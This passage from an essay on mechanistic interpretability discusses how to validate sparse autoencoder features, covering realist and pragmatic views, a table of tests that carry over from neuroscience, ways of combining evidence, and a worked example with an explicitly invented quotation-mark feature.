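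A description can also capture something real without matching a part of the mechanism. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of real patterns to argue that a linguistic theory of grammar can be true of a brain or network that has no hard-coded circuit for it.

Realists reply with the "no miracles" argument, which *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* adapts to neural networks. Traditionally, the argument is that a theory's success would be a miracle if the entities it describes didn't exist. This works only if the success is hard to achieve by other means. Korznikov and colleagues' partly random dictionaries came close to trained ones on several scores, so a dictionary can score high on those tests without its features being real. Correctly predicting the effect of an untried edit, where random dictionaries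 fail, would be a better basis for the argument.

Joshi and colleagues argue against the pragmatic view. They hold that success on a test task carries over to the real goal only if the test has ruled out other internal explanations that would fail for that goal.

If a feature is only a description, an analyst can test it with held-out reconstruction and prediction, provided they compare it with an equally large baseline. Disagreement between seeds shows that the description isn't the only good one, but doesn't make it false.

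### Which tests carry over to an SAE

| Test | What it needs | Physical source needed? | How to run it on an SAE | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance baseline | Random or untrained components, scored in the same way | No | Dictionaries with random parts; an SAE on a model with random weights | No claim by itself, but other scores now count as evidence |
| Stability | Repeated decompositions of the same or resampled data | No | New seeds and text samples, then one-to-one matching | The data claim, for this model and method |
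| Recurrence | Separate data or a separately trained model | No | A new SAE on another model, then correlation of activity on the same text | A stronger data claim, and weak support for a common source |
| Independent measurement | A record of the source that the decomposition didn't use | Yes, in its full form | Labels from whoever produced the text, as a partial substitute | The source claim, for the labelled property |
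| Intervention on the source | Control over the source | No, if the source is in the text | Edited prompts or altered training text | The source claim, under the tested conditions |
| Intervention on the component | Control over the component and a measurable output | No | Ablation or swaps, with random and matched controls | The use claim, on the tested inputs |
| Prediction | An outcome that played no part in the fit | No | A few features against a probe and a random dictionary | The data claim, and the source claim if someone measured the outcome separately |

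Chance baselines transfer completely to language models. An analyst can build a random dictionary or randomise a model's weights with some computing time, while neuroscientists have no comparable way to randomise a brain.

Stability tests transfer to language model features because they compare one decomposition with another, without reference to the source. The analyst should first remove features that did not form during training. Jedryszek and Crook, for example, count a feature only if the cosine between its encoder and decoder vectors exceeds 0.1.

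Testing for recurrence doesn't require a physical source either. Researchers can check whether a feature recurs in a second model, just as they would check whether a component recurs in a second person, though shared training text weakens the comparison.

Independent measurement is the one test that loses something essential, because a label records the text and not a variable inside the model.

Interventions on the source transfer because the analyst can edit the prompt or, at much greater cost, the training text.

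Interventions on the component work better in a language model than in a brain because of the exact access described earlier, but the dictionary still determines which vector to remove.

Prediction transfers because any separately recorded outcome will do, as long as the baselines have equal size and access.

### Combining the results

Passing several tests is weaker evidence than it seems if one fault could have caused every pass. As with reruns on one recording, the chances of passing multiply only if the tests are independent. If three tests use the same dictionary and one mistake in it determines all three results, a bad feature with a 10% chance of passing one test also has a 10% chance of passing all three.

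Training 95 SAEs on one model shows how the dictionary varies from one SAE to the next, but it covers only one example of how the model turned out. To get independent evidence about the model, the analyst has to change the model.

One can weigh a result by dividing the probability of a pass if the claim is true by the probability of a pass under the most plausible rival explanation. Suppose the rival is absorption, in which the "starts with S" feature usually fails to activate on the word "short". If absorbed and correct features both return in 95% of runs, the ratio is 1 and the stability test can't distinguish them. If a correct feature would be active on "short" 90% of the time and an absorbed one only 5%, the ratio for a test on that word is 18. The exact probabilities are rarely available, but rough guesses are often enough to choose the next test.

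Adding the scores together would also be a mistake. Barez and colleagues propose judging interpretability results on five dimensions, and stress that no single one is enough: attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and usefulness to people. That is good advice for a method, but the requirements for one feature depend on the claim. Excellent stability can't make up for a failed ablation when testing the use claim, while the data claim needs no ablation.

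Some failed tests refute a claim. If an analyst deletes every quotation mark from a passage and a "quotation mark" feature stays just as active, the feature doesn't track quotation marks there. A score no better than the chance baseline is less decisive, because it leaves the claim unsupported but doesn't show that it is false. An ablation with no effect is also inconclusive, because other components may have compensated.

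Other failures only weaken the claim. The strongest claim is that the feature is a single direction, followed by the claim that it is a subspace shared by several directions, and then by the claim that the information is somewhere in the layer. For the unstable features that Gerasimov and colleagues studied, the claim should be weakened from a direction to a subspace, because only their subspaces recurred across seeds.

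The task may require only a lower grade. According to Joshi and colleagues, any invertible linear recoding of the true variables is enough to sort inputs into two classes. Steering may need only the right subspace, while editing individual facts needs the individual variables.

### An invented feature

The feature and results in this example are invented. An analyst finds a feature in a language model's residual stream that seems to be active inside quotations.

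To test stability, the analyst trains 95 more SAEs, each with a new seed and a new sample of text. In 88 of them, some direction has a cosine of at least 0.7 with the original. In random dictionaries with the data's covariance, no direction has a cosine above 0.3 with it. The reappearance rate is therefore 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.86 to 0.96. This is just below Gerasimov and colleagues' cut-off of 0.95 for a stable feature, which would require a match in 91 runs, but the difference is too small to matter.

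The analyst then trains an SAE on a second model from another family. The activity of the closest feature in that SAE correlates at 0.74 with the original feature's activity on the same text. In 99 repeats of the search with one model's activity shifted along the text, the correlation never exceeds 0.12. The same procedure on copies of both models with random weights gives 0.30. The trained models therefore agree more than the comparison text alone can explain, although both probably learned from many of the same web pages.

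For the label match, a script marks which of 100,000 new tokens are inside quotations. It marks 10,000. The feature is active on 9,000 tokens, of which 8,200 are inside quotations, so it misses 1,800 and is wrongly active on 800:

rate of agreement = 8,200 / (8,200 + 1,800 + 800) = 76%

An unrelated feature with the same amount of activity would reach about 5%. The missed tokens include 1,400 inside single quotation marks, where the feature is never active. If the label covers only double quotation marks, agreement rises to 8,200/9,400, or 87%. The analyst chose this narrower label after seeing the errors, so they repeat the test on fresh text, where agreement is 86%. Deleting the opening double quotation mark also switches the feature off on 93% of the tokens that follow.

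Next comes the ablation. Where a quotation in double marks ends, the intact model gives the closing mark an average probability of 0.60. Removing the feature lowers this to 0.39. Removing any of 100 random directions, with the same length and the data's covariance, never lowers it below 0.57. Barez and colleagues define necessity as the share of performance that the ablation destroys:

necessity = 1 − 0.39/0.60 = 0.35

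They define specificity as the effect on the target behaviour divided by the total effect on the target and a set of control behaviours. The ablation changes the target probability by 0.21, and those of closing brackets, full stops and paragraph breaks by 0.02, 0.03 and 0.01:

specificity = 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.01) = 0.78

So the effect is fairly specific, but the model keeps almost two thirds of its original probability without the feature.

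Finally, the analyst compares the feature with a linear probe on the full activations and with the best single feature from a random dictionary, chosen with the same labels. On new text with double quotation marks, the AUC is 0.97 for the feature, 0.99 for the probe and 0.71 for the random dictionary feature. On text with single quotation marks, the feature is no better than chance, but the probe still reaches 0.90, though it was trained only on examples with double marks. The layer evidently contains information about quotations in general that this feature doesn't capture.

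The evidence clearly supports the data claim for a single direction in this model, with this type of SAE. A similar pattern of activity also appears in the second model, so it is not peculiar to one network.

The claim that the feature is a genuine source holds if the feature is described as "inside double quotation marks". The errors and the probe comparison both count against the broader description "inside a quotation", so the analyst should rename the feature.

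The evidence supports a limited version of the use claim. On this kind of text, the model's prediction of the closing mark depends partly on the vector the feature contributes. The evidence doesn't show that the model uses this vector as a single variable. Beating 100 random directions doesn't rule out a parasite, because a random direction is unlikely to act as one. The analyst could check whether ordinary activations inside and outside quotations already differ along the part of the direction that affects the closing mark. The label match, ablation and probe comparison also all use the same dictionary, so it would be worth repeating them with the matched feature in several of the other 88 dictionaries.

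### The same feature in 9 of 95 runs

Now suppose the feature reappears in only 9 of the 95 runs, while all the other results stay the same. The data claim then fails for the single direction, because the data don't reliably identify it. The label match and the ablation are still correct results about this particular feature, but the analyst can't call it "the model's quotation direction".

The match with the second model compared activity, not direction, so the other 86 runs may contain the same information spread over different directions. The analyst could next select the five features in each run that best match the label, then compare the runs by the subspaces these features span. As a baseline, the analyst would make the same selection from random dictionaries, because choosing by the label could itself produce some agreement.

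If the trained subspaces agree much better than the random ones, the data claim holds for a subspace. The analyst can also apply the source claim to the subspace after repeating the label match with all five features together. The use claim needs a new ablation that removes the whole subspace, in several runs, because removing one direction tests only one arbitrary way of dividing the subspace. If this ablation again lowers the probability of the closing mark far more than removing random five-dimensional subspaces does, the limited use claim holds at the lower grade.

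If the subspaces don't agree either, the original feature, which comes from one dictionary, still accurately detects double quotation marks. The analyst could use it to flag quotations, although the probe would do this slightly better.
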